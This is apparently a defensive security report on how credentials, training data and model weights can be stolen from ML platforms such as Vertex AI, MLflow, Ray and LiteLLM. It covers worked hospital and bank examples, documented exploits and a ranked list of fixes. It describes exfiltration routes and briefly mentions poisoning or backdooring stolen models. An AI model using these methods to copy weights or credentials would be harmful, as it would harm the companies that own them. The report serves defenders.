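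Chat sessions and agent memories are easy to overlook because no one assembled them as a dataset. A customer may type an account number into a chat, and an employee may paste in a password while asking for help.

Agents may also need keys to services outside Google. Google Cloud describes keeping these keys in Secret Manager, a project-owned vault where several agents can share them. XM Cyber does not list reading this vault among the default service agent's permissions. A customer may have added that permission so that its agents can use the keys, and an attacker with the service agent's credentials could then reach the outside services too.

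### A worked example

Suppose a hospital group has four teams that train models in one Google Cloud project. Between them they have 12 buckets containing 40 TB:

| Team | Buckets | Data | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmissions | 2 | 3 TB | Treatment records without names (2 TB); patients' names and doctors' notes (1 TB) |
| Imaging | 4 | 25 TB | Scans |
| Genetics | 3 | 9 TB | Genetic sequences |
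| Staff chatbot | 3 | 3 TB | Internal documents and saved chats |

A researcher on the readmissions team has permission to read one bucket, which holds 2 TB of treatment records without names. The researcher can also submit custom training jobs, which run under the project's default service agent and can read all 12 buckets. A thief with the researcher's login can therefore read 40 TB, 20 times as much as the hospital's list of user permissions shows.

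One of the chatbot's documents, a guide for new staff, contains the password to a billing database. The database holds 5 TB and accepts connections from the machines that run training jobs. The thief finds the password and reads the database too, which brings the reach to 45 TB.

To separate the teams, the hospital creates a service account for each one. The readmissions team's account can read only that team's two buckets, so a job that uses it can read 3 TB. But Google Cloud explains that a customer's account replaces the default one only for the job or model someone attaches it to. A thief can submit a job without attaching the new account, and that job runs under the default service agent, which can still read 45 TB.

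The hospital could remove the default service agent's access to the data, but some work may depend on that access. For instance, when a team runs a model over a large batch of stored records, Google Cloud still uses a service agent to read them, even if the team has configured its own account.

The hospital instead gives each team a separate Google Cloud project and moves the team's buckets into it. Each project has its own default service agent, with a role that covers only that project. The researcher can submit jobs only in the readmissions project, so even a job with no account attached can read just 3 TB. The guide with the billing password is now in the chatbot team's project, where the thief cannot open it.

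| Arrangement | Storage the thief can read | Opened by secrets found there | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's own permissions only | 2 TB in 1 bucket | None | 2 TB |
| One project with a shared service agent | 40 TB in 12 buckets | 5 TB | 45 TB |
| One project with an account for each team, default service agent unchanged | 40 TB in 12 buckets | 5 TB | 45 TB |
| A separate project and service agent for each team | 3 TB in 2 buckets | None | 3 TB |

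Separate projects reduce the data the researcher's login can open by more than 90%, to 3 TB. That still includes 1 TB that the hospital did not want the researcher to see. If the two buckets share patient numbers, the thief can use the names in one to identify the treatment records in the other. The hospital could prevent this by storing the names outside both buckets, where no training job can read them.

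The other teams' logins need their own calculations. A thief who takes over a chatbot engineer's account can read 3 TB of documents and chats, find the billing password in the guide and, if the database still accepts connections from that team's machines, read another 5 TB. If the hospital removes the password from the guide and changes it in case someone has already copied it, the thief could read only the first 3 TB.

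These figures hold only as long as the projects stay separate. If the imaging team lets the readmissions service agent read a 6 TB bucket of scans for a joint study, every login that can submit a readmissions job can then reach 9 TB instead of 3 TB. A review of user permissions would not show the change, because no one on the readmissions team has received a new role.

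## Tracing how model weights can be copied out

Model weights are stored as files, so an attacker with a stolen login can copy any weights that login can read. Models are harder to count than datasets because the platform routinely copies them. A team that trains and deploys one model may end up with four or five copies, including at least one in storage the team doesn't control.

### Where the copies are

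The model registry usually only points to files in the artifact store, as Hawkins shows for MLflow, SageMaker and Azure ML. A thief who can read the store can therefore copy the weights without opening the registry. The registry is still useful to a thief because it lists the best versions, while the store may also contain the output of every failed experiment. If a company restricts only the registry, the thief has to search longer but can still take the files.

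Vertex AI also requires a team to put a model's files in a Google storage bucket before importing it, according to Google Cloud's *Import models to Vertex AI*. The team can later export some kinds of model from the registry, which writes a new copy to a bucket. Google Cloud's *Export AutoML tabular models* describes downloading such a copy and running it on a company's own server or in another provider's cloud. The exported files stay in the bucket until someone deletes them, so an export made for a single test can leave weights in a bucket nobody associates with the model.

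When someone creates a model from files in storage, Google also copies those files to a separate bucket that it manages. The endpoint then loads the weights from Google's copy, according to Google Cloud's *Custom container requirements for inference*. Customers cannot change the files in that bucket, so to deploy new weights they have to create a new model, which produces another copy.

The endpoint's default account can read Google's copy. If a customer attaches its own service account to the endpoint, Google automatically gives that account read access to the bucket. Some identity must always have this access because the endpoint needs the weights to answer requests.

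Once the endpoint has started, its container also holds the weights. If a team instead builds the weights into the container image, the packaged software from which the container starts, anyone who can download that image can copy them.

| Copy | How it gets there | What lets someone take it |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact store | A training job saves its output | Read access to the bucket, or a login to a tracking server that passes on the files |
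| Registry export | Someone exports the model to a bucket | Permission to export and a bucket to export to; afterwards, read access to that bucket |
| Endpoint's container | The endpoint loads the weights when it starts | Control of code in the container, or access to an image that includes the weights |
| Provider's staging storage | Google copies the files when someone creates the model | The endpoint's workload identity |

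The last row describes Vertex AI. A company that uses another platform should ask the provider whether it keeps a similar copy.

On Vertex AI, exporting a model requires a different permission from viewing or listing one, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI access control with IAM*. Suppose the hospital group, while its four teams still share one project, takes the export permission away from the readmissions researcher. A thief with the researcher's login can no longer export a model directly, but three other routes may remain:

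- The researcher's role may allow them to read the bucket that holds the training output.
- A custom training job can still read every bucket through the default service agent, whose role also includes the export permission that the researcher has lost.
- If the researcher can deploy models, code inside a deployed model may be able to read Google's copies.

### IBM's four demonstrations

IBM's testers have copied models from four platforms, and their tool MLOKit automates the downloads. They started each time with a valid credential, so their work shows what a thief could do with a leaked login or key, but not how easy it is to get one.

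| Platform | Starting credential | Permissions needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure ML | A data scientist's token, obtained by phishing | The scientist's own access to the workspace and its models | Copies of the models available to the scientist |
| Vertex AI | An access token from an engineer's workstation | The engineer's own access, including permission to export and a bucket to export to | Copies of the models available to the engineer |
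| SageMaker | AWS keys from a public GitLab account | Read-only access to SageMaker and to S3, AWS's storage service | All the files of a chosen model |
| MLflow | A username and password from an Azure ML notebook | A login to the tracking server | All the files of a chosen model |

On Azure ML, the attacker listed the workspaces the scientist could open, then the models in them, and downloaded the ones they wanted. On Vertex AI, Hawkins and Thompson had to export the model to a bucket they could open with the stolen token before downloading the files. This export leaves a second copy of the model in the bucket unless the attacker deletes it.

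According to Hawkins, the SageMaker theft needed only two of AWS's ready-made policies, one for reading SageMaker and one for reading S3. The attacker used the SageMaker access to list the models and locate their files, then used the S3 access to download them. The attacker did not start a job, change a file or take over a workload identity. An attacker who already knew the files' location, perhaps from a training script, would need only the S3 permission.

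A company may give an auditor or a reporting tool read-only access because such an account cannot damage anything. To replace a SageMaker model with a poisoned one, Hawkins also needed permission to write to S3. If the company ranks its accounts by what they can change, a read-only account that can steal every model may therefore rank near the bottom.

The attacker in the MLflow theft needed no cloud permissions of their own, because users of a tracking server normally share its access to the artifact store. An administrator who checks the bucket's access list might see only the server and miss everyone who can log in to it.

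### From one deployed model to the others

IBM's testers took copies from places the customer controls. In the second ModeLeak finding, Unit 42 also took copies from Google's own storage, starting from a single deployed model.

In the scenario, an attacker publishes a malicious model in a public repository. An unsuspecting data scientist downloads the model, imports it into Vertex AI and deploys it. To test what would happen next, the researchers altered the container image of their own model to give them remote control, then deployed the model in a test project.

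The endpoint ran in a separate Google-managed project under a read-only account. The researchers tried to create, change and delete resources in that project and failed. But the account could list the project's clusters (groups of machines that run containers) and see which containers were on them. Some of these containers belonged to models that other teams had deployed from the same customer project. The researchers could download the container images of all the models deployed from that customer project.

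The account could also list and copy the buckets in the Google-managed project. These contained the files of every deployed model, in numbered folders that the researchers could match to entries in the customer's registry. The researchers therefore had the trained models as well as the software that ran them.

Some of the files were adapters. When a customer fine-tunes a large language model on Vertex AI by training it further on their own examples, the platform stores what the model has learned as an adapter. The researchers copied an adapter from the bucket even though Google's console showed a disabled export button for this kind of model. A customer who saw that button might have concluded that nobody could take the adapter out.

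Unit 42 concludes that permission to deploy a model could give access to all the other models in a vulnerable project. The researchers do not report reaching models in another customer project. While the hospital's four teams shared a project, a malicious model deployed by the chatbot team could have copied the imaging team's model, but this was probably no longer possible after the hospital separated their projects.

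### What Google fixed

Unit 42 mentions fixes that cover this finding too but doesn't describe them, and Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* has no entry for ModeLeak. Later research suggests that at least some of the access remained.

*Pickle in the Middle* describes an attack that Unit 42 reported to Google in March 2026. The attacker needed no access to the victim's project, only its ID, which is often public. The weakness was in the SDK that developers use to upload models to Vertex AI. If a developer did not choose a storage bucket for the upload, the SDK generated a bucket name from the project's ID and region. It checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it.

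An attacker could therefore create the bucket before the victim did. The victim would then upload the model to the attacker's bucket, which let the attacker steal it. The attacker could also replace the file with a malicious one before Google's service read it, about 2.5 seconds after the upload. In the researchers' test, an automated program replaced the file in 1.4 seconds.

When the victim deployed the altered model, the model's code obtained a token from the metadata service. The token belonged to an account with the same name as the one in ModeLeak. The token gave read access to the files of other deployments in the same Google-managed project, including a complete model with its trained weights.

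Google fixed the upload in two steps. On 31 March 2026 it added a random value to the bucket's name, and on 15 April it added a check that the bucket belongs to the right project. The Hacker News (2026) points out that the faulty code is in the kit, so a company has to update every copy, including those in notebooks and training pipelines, to version 1.148.0 or later.

These changes stop an outsider from hijacking an upload, but they don't limit what the endpoint's account can read once malicious code is running. Unit 42 mentions no other fix. Google may have narrowed the account's access without announcing it, but a company should assume that one malicious model can be used to copy the others until its own test shows otherwise.

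Predictable bucket names had already caused a similar problem in Vertex AI Experiments. In February 2026 Google Cloud published a bulletin about the flaw, which let attackers without a login steal or poison customers' models. Google had fixed it in version 1.133.0.

### Copying a model and imitating one

An attacker who cannot reach any copy of the model may still be able to imitate it by sending it many inputs, recording its answers and training another model to give similar ones. "Model extraction" can mean either this or copying the files. Hawkins and Thompson distinguish their work from an earlier academic attack on BigML, in which the attacker could only query a model and learn from its predictions. Their attacks use stolen credentials to take the model itself.

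A copy has exactly the same weights as the original, but how closely an imitation matches it depends on the model. Suppose a simple fraud model multiplies each of 20 facts about a payment by a weight, adds a fixed number and returns the exact total. An attacker has to find 21 unknown numbers, and each query gives one equation, so 21 well-chosen payments are enough to work out the whole model.

Nobody could realistically solve for the weights of a large language model in this way. An imitator would instead get a model that behaves similarly on the kinds of input they tried, and would have to pay for the queries and the training.

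Imitating a model and copying its weights also require different defences. An attacker needs only an endpoint key to imitate a model, so storage permissions won't prevent it. Query limits can slow imitation, but they don't stop someone from copying the weights from a bucket, which requires no queries.

### What a thief gains from the full weights

A thief with the full weights can run the model on their own machines, where the owner can't see what they do or cut off their access. Hawkins and Thompson give the example of a model that predicts commodity futures prices, which a thief could use to trade. A competitor could fine-tune a stolen model and build a product on it. According to Hawkins, a thief could also add hidden behaviour to the model and redistribute it, or study it for clues to the owner's business strategy.

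A criminal with a private copy can also look for payments that the bank's fraud model misses, and do so without sending the live model test requests that the bank could log and limit.

Hawkins warns that stolen model files may also contain passwords that open other systems, so defenders working out what a login can reach should search model files for secrets too. Hawkins and Thompson add that a thief could extract sensitive training data from a stolen model, though they don't demonstrate this. How much a thief could recover would depend on the model and how the company trained it.

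The thief also needs hardware that can run the model. A fraud-detection model may run on a laptop, but a language model with 70 billion parameters (another word for its weights) needs about 140 gigabytes of memory just to hold them at two bytes each. Anyone who can rent cloud machines can get that much memory fairly easily.

Unlike a leaked password, a copied model can't be revoked. The bank can retrain its fraud model so that the stolen copy is less useful for predicting what the live model will do, but the copy will still work.

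### What an adapter is worth without its base model

An adapter cannot answer a question by itself. In a common design called low-rank adaptation, fine-tuning leaves the base model's weights unchanged and learns a correction to some of its matrices, which are large grids of weights. If W is one of those matrices, the fine-tuned model uses

W + BA

where A and B are two much smaller matrices. The adapter file contains A and B but not W. A thief can multiply A and B to get the correction, but without W there is nothing to correct.

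The value of a stolen adapter therefore depends mainly on whether the thief can get the same base model. If the base model is public, the thief can download it and add the adapter to get the complete fine-tuned model. If the base model is available only through its provider's service, the thief would have to steal it too, or get the service to load the adapter. The adapter won't work with a different base model, because that model's matrices contain different numbers and may be a different size.

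Unit 42 calls adapters "an invaluable target for attackers" and warns that they could reveal sensitive information from the fine-tuning data. Calling them invaluable is reasonable where the base model is public. But the adapters in Unit 42's test came from models whose export Google had disabled, and Unit 42 does not describe running an adapter or recovering any data from one. Its summary says the attack exposed language models as well as their adapters, but the only language-model files it describes finding in the buckets are adapters.

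An attacker who can't use a stolen adapter today can keep it and start using it if the provider later publishes the base model or someone leaks it.

### How long a copy takes

The time to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the connection speed. A model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each is 140 GB, or 1,120 billion bits. At 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s), the copy takes 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes. At 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s), it takes 112,000 seconds, or about 31 hours.

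For the adapter, suppose that the same model has 80 layers and that fine-tuning corrects four square matrices in each, every one of them 8,192 numbers wide. The adapter has a rank of 16, which means that B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. The size follows in four steps:

1. Each pair of A and B contains 2 × 16 × 8,192 = 262,144 numbers.
2. Four matrices in each of 80 layers make 320 pairs.
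3. The adapter therefore contains about 84 million numbers.
4. At 2 bytes each, they take up about 168 megabytes (MB).

The adapter is more than 800 times smaller than the full model. The bank's fraud model could be even smaller, and the table uses an assumed size of 50 MB for it.

| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Time at 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights, 70 billion parameters | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 31 hours |
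| Rank-16 adapter | 168 MB | 1.3 seconds | 2.2 minutes |
| Fraud model | 50 MB | 0.4 seconds | 40 seconds |

Real transfers are somewhat slower, because connections rarely reach their full speed. But if a company stores each parameter in one byte instead of two, the file is half the size and takes half as long to copy.

Short-lived tokens protect large models better than small ones. Suppose a thief copies a one-hour token and cannot renew it. At 1 Gbit/s, the thief can download the full 140 GB model in about 20 minutes. At 10 Mbit/s, the token expires after 4.5 GB, about 3% of the model, but the thief could copy both the adapter and the fraud model in the first three minutes. A thief who controls the endpoint or a training job can keep requesting new tokens, and could eventually copy the full weights even at the slower speed.

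A thief with a storage credential can often avoid the company's office network by downloading the files directly from the cloud provider or copying them to a rented machine in the same cloud. A limit on outgoing traffic slows the thief only if the files must leave through a network the company controls, such as the one around its training machines. Even there, with a limit of 10 Mbit/s, the company would have more than a day to notice a theft of the full weights but only about two minutes to notice a theft of the adapter.

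## Ranking the routes by what attackers have done

Researchers working with permission carried out nearly all the thefts described so far. A defender who cannot close every route at once needs to know which ones criminals use.

Theft from a real company is the strongest evidence that attackers use a route, but companies rarely publish the details. Security companies gather some evidence with honeypots, which are decoy servers that look vulnerable and record what attackers do to them. For instance, Sekoia ran a decoy of Flowise, a tool for building AI agents, and an attacker stole its credentials and tried to misuse its agent. Such a recording shows that attackers know a method and are looking for places to use it, but it doesn't show how many companies they have stolen from. A laboratory demonstration shows only that the method works under the researchers' conditions.

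### The MLflow webhook flaw

MLflow can send automatic messages, called webhooks, to other systems about events in the model registry. The bank might use one to post to a chat channel whenever someone registers a new version of the fraud model. The user chooses the address the webhook goes to, and a test feature sends a sample message there and shows the user the reply.

The test therefore makes the server send a request to an address someone else chose, which is what an SSRF attack needs. OSV's *CVE-2026-2393* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes an earlier problem with the same feature. MLflow did not restrict webhook addresses, so an attacker could supply an internal one. Version 3.10.0 added SSRF protection, but attackers could bypass it.

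MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), the official record of the newer flaw, CVE-2026-64849, gives two reasons. MLflow checked only the address the user typed. If that address returned a redirect, an instruction to go to another address, MLflow followed it without a second check. An attacker could supply a public address that redirected to the metadata service, and the test feature would return the service's response.

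The other weakness was that MLflow looked up a website's name twice, once for the check and again when it sent the message. Someone who controls the name can change where it points between the two lookups, so MLflow could approve one machine and contact another.

Some metadata services reject requests that lack a special header, so whether the response contains a token depends on the cloud and its settings. The flaw still scores 9.3 out of 10 for severity because the attack is simple, needs no login or user action, and can expose secrets belonging to systems beyond MLflow.

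| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The flaw becomes public |
| 17 August | MITRE publishes the official record, and attacks begin within hours, according to the security company watchTowr |
| 19 August | The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, adds the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities |
| 2 September | CISA's deadline for federal agencies to deal with the flaw |
| 2 October | MITRE narrows the affected versions to those from 3.3.0 up to, but not including, 3.15.0 |

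Version 3.15.0 fixes the flaw. A company that waited for an official record before patching would have lost 15 days and had only hours left before the attacks started.

By default, anyone who can reach an MLflow server can use its webhook feature. MITRE later clarified that if a company turns on MLflow's built-in login, the attacker needs valid credentials. But someone who steals a data scientist's MLflow password could still use the flaw to target the server's workload identity.

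### Whether anyone lost credentials through MLflow

No public report names a victim of this flaw. Arghire, in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, quotes a warning from watchTowr that attackers are using the flaw to "exfiltrate cloud credentials and secrets", which suggests that they have succeeded. But watchTowr analyst Yordan Ganchev was more cautious in Cyber Daily, saying that evidence from the company's decoys shows attackers targeting cloud-hosted MLflow servers "in an attempt to extract credentials". CISA's listing does not show whether any theft succeeded, because the agency counts attempts as exploitation.

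Rescana's *Active Exploitation of MLflow SSRF Vulnerability (CVE-2026-64849) Enables Cloud Credential Theft* goes much further, claiming "several confirmed incidents" in which attackers stole cloud credentials and used them to install cryptocurrency miners or create new accounts. Rescana, which sells risk management software, names no organization and gives no evidence for the incidents. It also describes attackers sending their request to a different part of MLflow from the one in the official record. Defenders should not treat its claim as confirmation that these attacks happened.

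The number of vulnerable servers is also unknown. Arghire puts MLflow's downloads at more than 60 million a month, but Robbie Mueller of the security company ArmorCode told Cyber Daily that downloads are a poor way to estimate exposure. An automated pipeline may download the same package every time it runs.

Attackers have been trying to exploit a second MLflow flaw since July. CrowdSec's *MLflow Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-2652)* explains that even when companies had turned on the built-in login, a newer part of the server still answered requests without a password. An outsider could list the server's jobs, submit new ones and read the results. A related flaw, CVE-2026-0545, let an outsider run code if the company had enabled certain job functions.

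CrowdSec, which collects reports of attacks from a network of servers, recorded 352 signals of exploitation from 129 internet addresses over 17 days. It classes 79% of the attempts as efforts to take over infrastructure, 17% as preparation for ransomware and 5% as data theft, but doesn't explain how it determined these purposes. The publicly available attack only requests a list of jobs, which reveals little about what the attacker would do next, so the percentages are weak evidence that attackers don't want models.

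Turning on the login in MLflow 3.9 would have kept anonymous attackers away from the webhook test, but could have left the job feature open to them. MLflow's developers fixed the login flaw in version 3.10.0, though their advisory lists 3.11.0 as the first version confirmed safe. Upgrading to 3.15.0 fixes both flaws.

### ShadowRay

The evidence from Ray clusters is stronger, because researchers found attackers' programs running on real companies' machines. Companies can run Ray on their own machines as well as on Vertex AI, and anyone who can reach the dashboard of such a cluster over the network could submit a job without logging in and so take control of the machines.

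Researchers reported this to Ray's developer, Anyscale, in 2023 along with four other flaws. Anyscale fixed the other four but disputed this one, CVE-2023-48022, because Ray is designed to run code and Anyscale tells customers in the documentation to keep it on a protected network. Oligo Security objected that some settings encouraged in Ray's own deployment guides could expose the dashboard to the internet. It also found that many scanning tools ignore disputed flaws, so a company could scan its systems and get no warning.

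Oligo named the flaw ShadowRay and described the first campaign in March 2024. The earliest sign of an attack it found dated from 5 September 2023, before the flaw became public. The *ShadowRay* entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods, lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the targets and describes the campaign as the first known attack on AI workloads through flaws in AI infrastructure.

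A different group of attackers exploited the same weakness in the second campaign. *ShadowRay 2.0*, another Oligo report (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), describes how the group used Ray's scheduling to spread from one machine to the rest of a cluster, then used captured clusters to search for others. Ray still had no patched version in November 2025.

Both reports mix what attackers took with what they could have taken:

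| | First campaign (report of March 2024) | Second campaign (report of November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What attackers took | Computing power and password hashes (scrambled passwords that a thief can try to crack) | Computing power and the login to a production database |
| What they could reach | Database logins, SSH keys, cloud services, and tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Stripe and Slack | Cloud credentials, source code, datasets and model weights |
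| How many systems | Thousands of compromised servers in hundreds of clusters | More than 230,000 servers reachable from the internet, with no total for those compromised |

Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed that only some of the 230,000 servers were vulnerable or compromised, and some were decoys, so 230,000 is not the number of victims. The 2024 figures are closer to a count of victims, and they are compatible with each other because one cluster contains many machines. Oligo also estimated that the attackers in the first campaign might have controlled hardware and computing time worth almost $1 billion, which is not a measure of the victims' losses.

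The stolen database login is especially relevant to an inventory of credentials. The attackers found it in the environment variables and settings files of Ray jobs, and it gave full administrator access to a database behind a live application. Hawkins had judged from IBM's client work that training machines often hold such passwords.

Most of the activity was cryptocurrency mining. The second group preferred clusters with expensive graphics processors and limited its use of each machine to about 60% so the owners would be less likely to notice. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. An attacker who wants computing power has a reason to stay quiet and leave the data alone, though they could use the same access to sell the data later.

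### Model files within the attackers' reach

On one machine in the second campaign, Lumelsky and Elbaz found a compressed archive of 240 GB that contained a company's source code, models and datasets. They also found weight files on other compromised machines. They write that attackers "could steal" the models and do not report that anyone did. (They add that the archive would expand to petabytes. That would need a compression ratio of more than 4,000 to 1, which is hard to believe for model weights.)

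The attackers probably had enough time to copy the whole archive. Oligo saw one of their remote connections stay open for 22 hours. At 25 Mbit/s, that is long enough to copy about 248 GB, slightly more than the archive's size. Oligo does not link this connection to the machine that held the archive, so the calculation shows only that a theft of that size was practical.

Oligo might also have missed such a theft if the attacker copied the model through a remote connection. Much of its evidence comes from the job history on Ray's dashboard, which can show that an attacker opened a connection but would not normally list the commands typed through it.

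### LiteLLM gateways

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that passes a company's requests to language model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so it can hold a key for each provider and read every prompt and answer. It isn't an MLOps platform, but it is a useful comparison because it also stores many credentials in one place. Wiz, a cloud security company, finds it in about a third of cloud environments.

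In Microsoft's *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, Gund and Maniath (2026) describe criminals exploiting LiteLLM gateways, collecting credentials, securing continued access and mining cryptocurrency. Capstone Technologies Group's second-hand summary of Microsoft's findings, *LiteLLM Gateway Flaws Let Attackers Deploy XMRig on AI Infrastructure*, says the attackers sent stolen API keys out of the gateways.

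Wiz set up decoys to record attacks, scanned the internet and tested the software. Its decoys recorded attacks on LiteLLM that included credential theft and cryptocurrency mining, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026).

*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports a scan of 3,074 gateways on the public internet, of which 9.6%, or about 295, accepted the default administrator key or required no login. This figure measures how many gateways an outsider could enter, and some of them may never have had an intruder.

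In the tests, Wiz looked for what an intruder could do next. LiteLLM's server runs safety checks that administrators write as code, so anyone with the administrator key could take full control of the machine. Another feature forwards requests to any address an administrator chooses. Wiz showed that an intruder could use it to steal cloud credentials, much as in the MLflow attack. LiteLLM has fixed the code-execution problem, but Wiz says the forwarding feature has no fix because it does not count as a vulnerability.

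Attackers have since exploited one of the flaws Wiz discovered. LiteLLM can connect models to outside tools, such as a database or a code repository, and the flaw let an outsider with a meaningless token open a session with them. Wiz saw the attacks on its decoys, and CISA added the flaw to the same list as the MLflow flaw. Attackers can therefore start using a technique within months of its demonstration in a laboratory, so defenders have to update their ranking when that happens.

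The consequence documented in the most detail came in October, when attackers used a leaked LiteLLM master key that nobody had revoked, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). They stole tokens for GitHub, the code-hosting service, and hijacked a software project's release process. They then published a malicious package on PyPI, where Python programmers get shared code. The package stole credentials from people who installed it and left a backdoor on their machines.

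### No confirmed theft of weights

None of these reports confirms that an attacker stole model weights through an MLOps platform. The closest public evidence is that researchers have copied weights from Azure ML, Vertex AI, SageMaker and MLflow, and that attackers have controlled Ray machines that held weights.

Such theft may still happen without being reported. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice, and a company that does notice may have no duty to announce it. Decoys are also unlikely to record this kind of theft, because they attract people who search the internet for any vulnerable server. Someone who wants a particular bank's fraud model would look for a way into that bank. They might phish a data scientist and download the model with the scientist's own permissions, as IBM's testers did. In the platform's logs, the download might look like the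 scientist's normal work.

For the same reason, the evidence is more useful for ranking routes open to the whole internet than routes that start with a stolen login. The lack of reports of stolen Azure ML logins is only weak evidence that they are rare.

### Deciding what to fix first

A defender should start with any system that outsiders can reach and that attackers are known to target. Suppose the bank runs MLflow 3.12 on the internet without a login, and has also given three contractors write access to its Azure ML storage account. The contractors' logins give access to more data, but an attacker would first have to steal one. Attackers can find and exploit the MLflow server automatically, so the bank should secure it the same day.

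The bank may have very little time to react once someone gets in. The Hacker News' *Human Attacker Exploits Marimo RCE, Reaches SSH Bastion in Eight Seconds* (2026) reports that one attacker took eight seconds to move from Marimo, an open-source notebook, to a bastion, a machine that controls entry to a private network. A security team that waits for an alert before it fixes a known vulnerability could not respond that quickly.

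Once nothing vulnerable is open to the internet, the ranking depends more on what each login can reach and less on how strong the evidence is. The contractors' route then moves to the top of the bank's list, although the only public evidence for it comes from demonstrations. A company that has never used Ray or LiteLLM can skip those rows in the table below, however strong the evidence.

| Rank | Route | Strongest evidence | What attackers or testers obtained |
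|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Submitting jobs to a Ray cluster open to the internet | Theft from real systems in two campaigns | Computing power, password hashes and a database login; weights were within reach |
| 2 | Using a leaked LiteLLM master key | Reported theft with a known consequence | GitHub tokens, then control of a software release |
| 3 | Exploiting flaws in LiteLLM gateways | Attacks observed by Microsoft, and attempts on Wiz's decoys | Credentials and computing power |
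| 4 | Exploiting the Marimo notebook flaw | Reported attacks | Access to a second machine within eight seconds |
| 5 | Using MLflow's webhook test to reach the metadata service | Attempts on watchTowr's decoys, with no named victim | No confirmed theft; attackers sought cloud credentials |
| 6 | Using MLflow's job feature without a login | Attempts recorded by CrowdSec | No confirmed theft |
| 7 | Copying models or datasets with a stolen platform login or key | Demonstrations by IBM, which has also carried out one such attack for clients | Full model files and private datasets |
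| 8 | Taking over a Vertex AI service agent or endpoint account | Laboratory demonstrations by Unit 42 and XM Cyber | Data across a project, and the files of other deployed models |
| 9 | Changing notebooks or scripts in Azure ML's storage | Laboratory demonstrations by NetSPI and Orca Security | Tokens for users and machines, and secrets from key vaults |

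## Closing the routes to keys, data and weights

The bank should start with its MLflow server, because anyone on the internet can reach it. The bank should upgrade the server the same day to version 3.15.0, which fixes the webhook flaw, according to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). An upgrade removes only known flaws, so the bank then needs changes that limit the damage from the next flaw or stolen password.

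It makes sense to keep outsiders off the platform first, because that protects every asset at once, and then to limit what each login and job can read. Controls on copying files out can come last, because they help only after an attacker has got in.

### Taking the platform off the public internet

A server on a private network accepts connections only from the company's own machines and from staff using a VPN, an encrypted link into that network. Attackers who scan the internet for MLflow or Ray won't find servers on such a network. Ray's developer relies on this protection.

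A platform with a private address still needs a login, though, because an attacker who has phished an employee may already be on the network, and SSRF can carry an outsider's requests inside. CraftedSignal (2026) warns that attackers could use the MLflow flaw to reach internal tools for managing containers and applications, and perhaps run code through them.

A private network around the platform does not protect model storage outside it. In IBM's SageMaker scenario, the thief used leaked AWS keys to download the model from S3. Hawkins therefore recommends restricting which addresses can connect to the model storage. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic described a similar rule that rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved networks, even if the credentials are valid. The goal is to "render stolen tokens useless from an attacker's own infrastructure". A thief would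 then have to work from a machine inside an approved network, such as one running a hijacked training job.

Researchers can no longer open the platform from any laptop, and a university partner needs a VPN account. The administrator also has to list every outside service that has a legitimate reason to read the storage, because any service left off stops working when the rule takes effect.

### Requiring a login that works

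MLflow's own login is off until an administrator turns it on when starting the server, according to MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password*. OSV's *CVE-2026-2635* (2026) describes a default password in MLflow's settings file that let outsiders get past the login. The bank should change that password before the server accepts any connections. It should also check what new users can see, because in version 3.0.1 everyone who logged in had read permission by default. Administrators can change this in the configuration.

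NVD's *CVE-2025-15381* describes how any logged-in MLflow user, even one with no permissions, could read the traces of any experiment. (A trace is a step-by-step record of what an AI application did.) After several flaws of this kind, the bank should not rely on MLflow's login alone. A gateway in front of the server can require the company's normal sign-in before a request reaches MLflow.

Hawkins recommends multi-factor authentication for signing in to the platform and, if possible, a separate account that each person uses only for machine learning systems. With a separate account, a thief who phishes a scientist's everyday email login gets no access to the platform, though the scientist has to manage a second account.

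Anthropic uses hardware security keys, which defeat fake login pages because they work only with the genuine website. They would not have stopped the phishing in IBM's Azure ML scenario, where the victim signs in on Microsoft's real page and approves a session that the attacker started. Administrators can block this type of sign-in in Microsoft's access policies, but people who use it on machines without a browser would then need another way to log in.

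### Replacing saved keys

A key that nobody has saved cannot leak from a notebook or a log. In Azure ML, the bank can switch a datastore from a saved credential to identity-based access. To avoid breaking jobs, it can make the change in this order:

1. Find out which people and jobs use the key.
2. Give their identities permission to read the data.
3. Switch the datastore or script to identity-based access and run each job once.
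4. Revoke the old key.

Until the bank revokes the key, anyone who finds a copy in an old notebook or support ticket can still use it to access the data. Companies may be tempted to skip this last step because everything already works without it.

The one exception is the Azure ML workspace's own storage account, where the bank can't turn off key access because compute instances require it. The bank can still turn off key access on the separate account that holds the payment records, and keep as little as possible in the workspace's account.

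Other systems, including MLflow's login, BigML and most outside language model services, accept only a password or key. Hawkins advises scientists to fetch such secrets from a secret manager, a vault that gives them to approved identities, instead of writing them in the notebook. This protects the secrets from someone who copies the notebook file, but not from someone who can add code to the notebook and wait for a colleague to run it, because that code can fetch the secrets too. For personal access tokens, such as the Azure DevOps token left on a shared drive, Hawkins recommends an expiry date.

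The replacement tokens should be short-lived, particularly for administrators. Anthropic makes holders of privileged cloud identities sign in again every hour. A few administrators can tolerate that, but it would irritate a researcher who works in a notebook all day. Hourly sign-in also does little against an attacker who still controls the machine and can request new tokens.

Scientists like static keys because they work from anywhere and for anyone. Once the keys are gone, a scientist can no longer send a colleague a script and expect it to run, because the colleague needs their own permission. Some old jobs will also fail until an administrator finds out what access they were using.

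### Giving each project its own identity and storage

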